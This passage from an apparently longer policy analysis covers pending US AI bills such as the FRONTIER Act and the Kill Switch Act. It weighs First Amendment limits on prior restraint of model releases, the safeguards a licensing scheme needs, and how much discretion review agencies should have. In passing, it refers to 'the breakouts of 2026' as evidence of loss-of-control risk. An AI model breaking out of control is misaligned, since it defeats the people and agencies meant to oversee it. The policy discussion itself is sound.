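| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |

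*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends in early January. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency and audits, which puts SB 53 at risk. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unreleased.

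Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump can still veto a bill, and he has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

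### The First Amendment

A law that bars a release until an official has acted may violate the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules against publishing something without the government's permission.

The First Amendment objection works only if releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody reads. They expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's protected speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends the broader view that a model's output is speech rather than conduct. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights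 unclear but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a government licence to publish an encryption program online. A Ninth Circuit panel held the restrictions unconstitutional in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing it never completed, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. The government had meanwhile loosened the rules, and the dispute left open whether the original restrictions were constitutional.

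Mark and Scher identify four safeguards that a licensing scheme needs if the First Amendment does apply: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990) shows why promptness matters. Dallas required sexually oriented businesses to get a licence, which the police could not issue until city inspectors had approved the premises. The ordinance set no deadline for the inspections. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional because the city could keep a business waiting indefinitely.

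A rule that no developer may release a model until the agency finishes its review has the same defect if the review has no end date. This is a reason for the 75-day maximum in the rewritten clause, even though a slow agency will sometimes let a model through unexamined. Wording D (no release without written approval) is harder to defend because it has neither a time limit nor a standard for approval. Clear standards therefore help the public enforce a review and the government defend it. The two aims conflict mainly over what should happen when the agency does not respond.

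The government would also have to justify the restriction itself. A judge would require less justification if the rule had nothing to do with what a model expresses. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon arguably concerns content, in which case the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard for biological weapons but might struggle with the risk of losing control of a model, because some judges would find that risk too abstract. They wrote in September 2025, before the breakouts of 2026 made that risk much easier to prove.

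Some free-speech advocates are more worried about abuse. Eternally Radical Idea's *The online 'safety' trap* warns that a government with a kill switch could suppress models that embarrass its officials or come from developers who defy it. This is a good objection to a broad discretionary power, but a weaker one to a duty to review every model above a published threshold, because that duty leaves officials less room to single out a company they dislike. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (May 2026) similarly prefers formal procedures that are hard to abuse to improvised control of releases. The government's present framework offers no assurance against abuse while it stays secret.

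The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a company can promise to hold back its own models for as long as it likes.

### What discretion is good for

A fixed trigger for review becomes outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a model below today's threshold may soon be as dangerous as one above it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. An agency with discretion could review a small, worrying model without waiting for Congress.

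Discretion also lets a small staff spend three months on one alarming model and an afternoon on a routine update. A duty to review everything would give both the same deadline, and the alarming model might get too little attention. A duty to stop dangerous models would be even riskier. By the time officials learn of a danger, hospitals or power companies may depend on the model, so switching it off could also hurt people. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rules.

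These are strong reasons not to dictate the result of a review and fair reasons to exempt minor updates, but they do not justify letting an official ignore a request or a warning. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, so requiring an agency to answer each serious request would not overwhelm it. Referrals under the FRONTIER Act should be rarer still. If a licensed verifier warns that a model could soon kill dozens of people and the Secretary decides to leave it running, writing down the reasons is a small burden.
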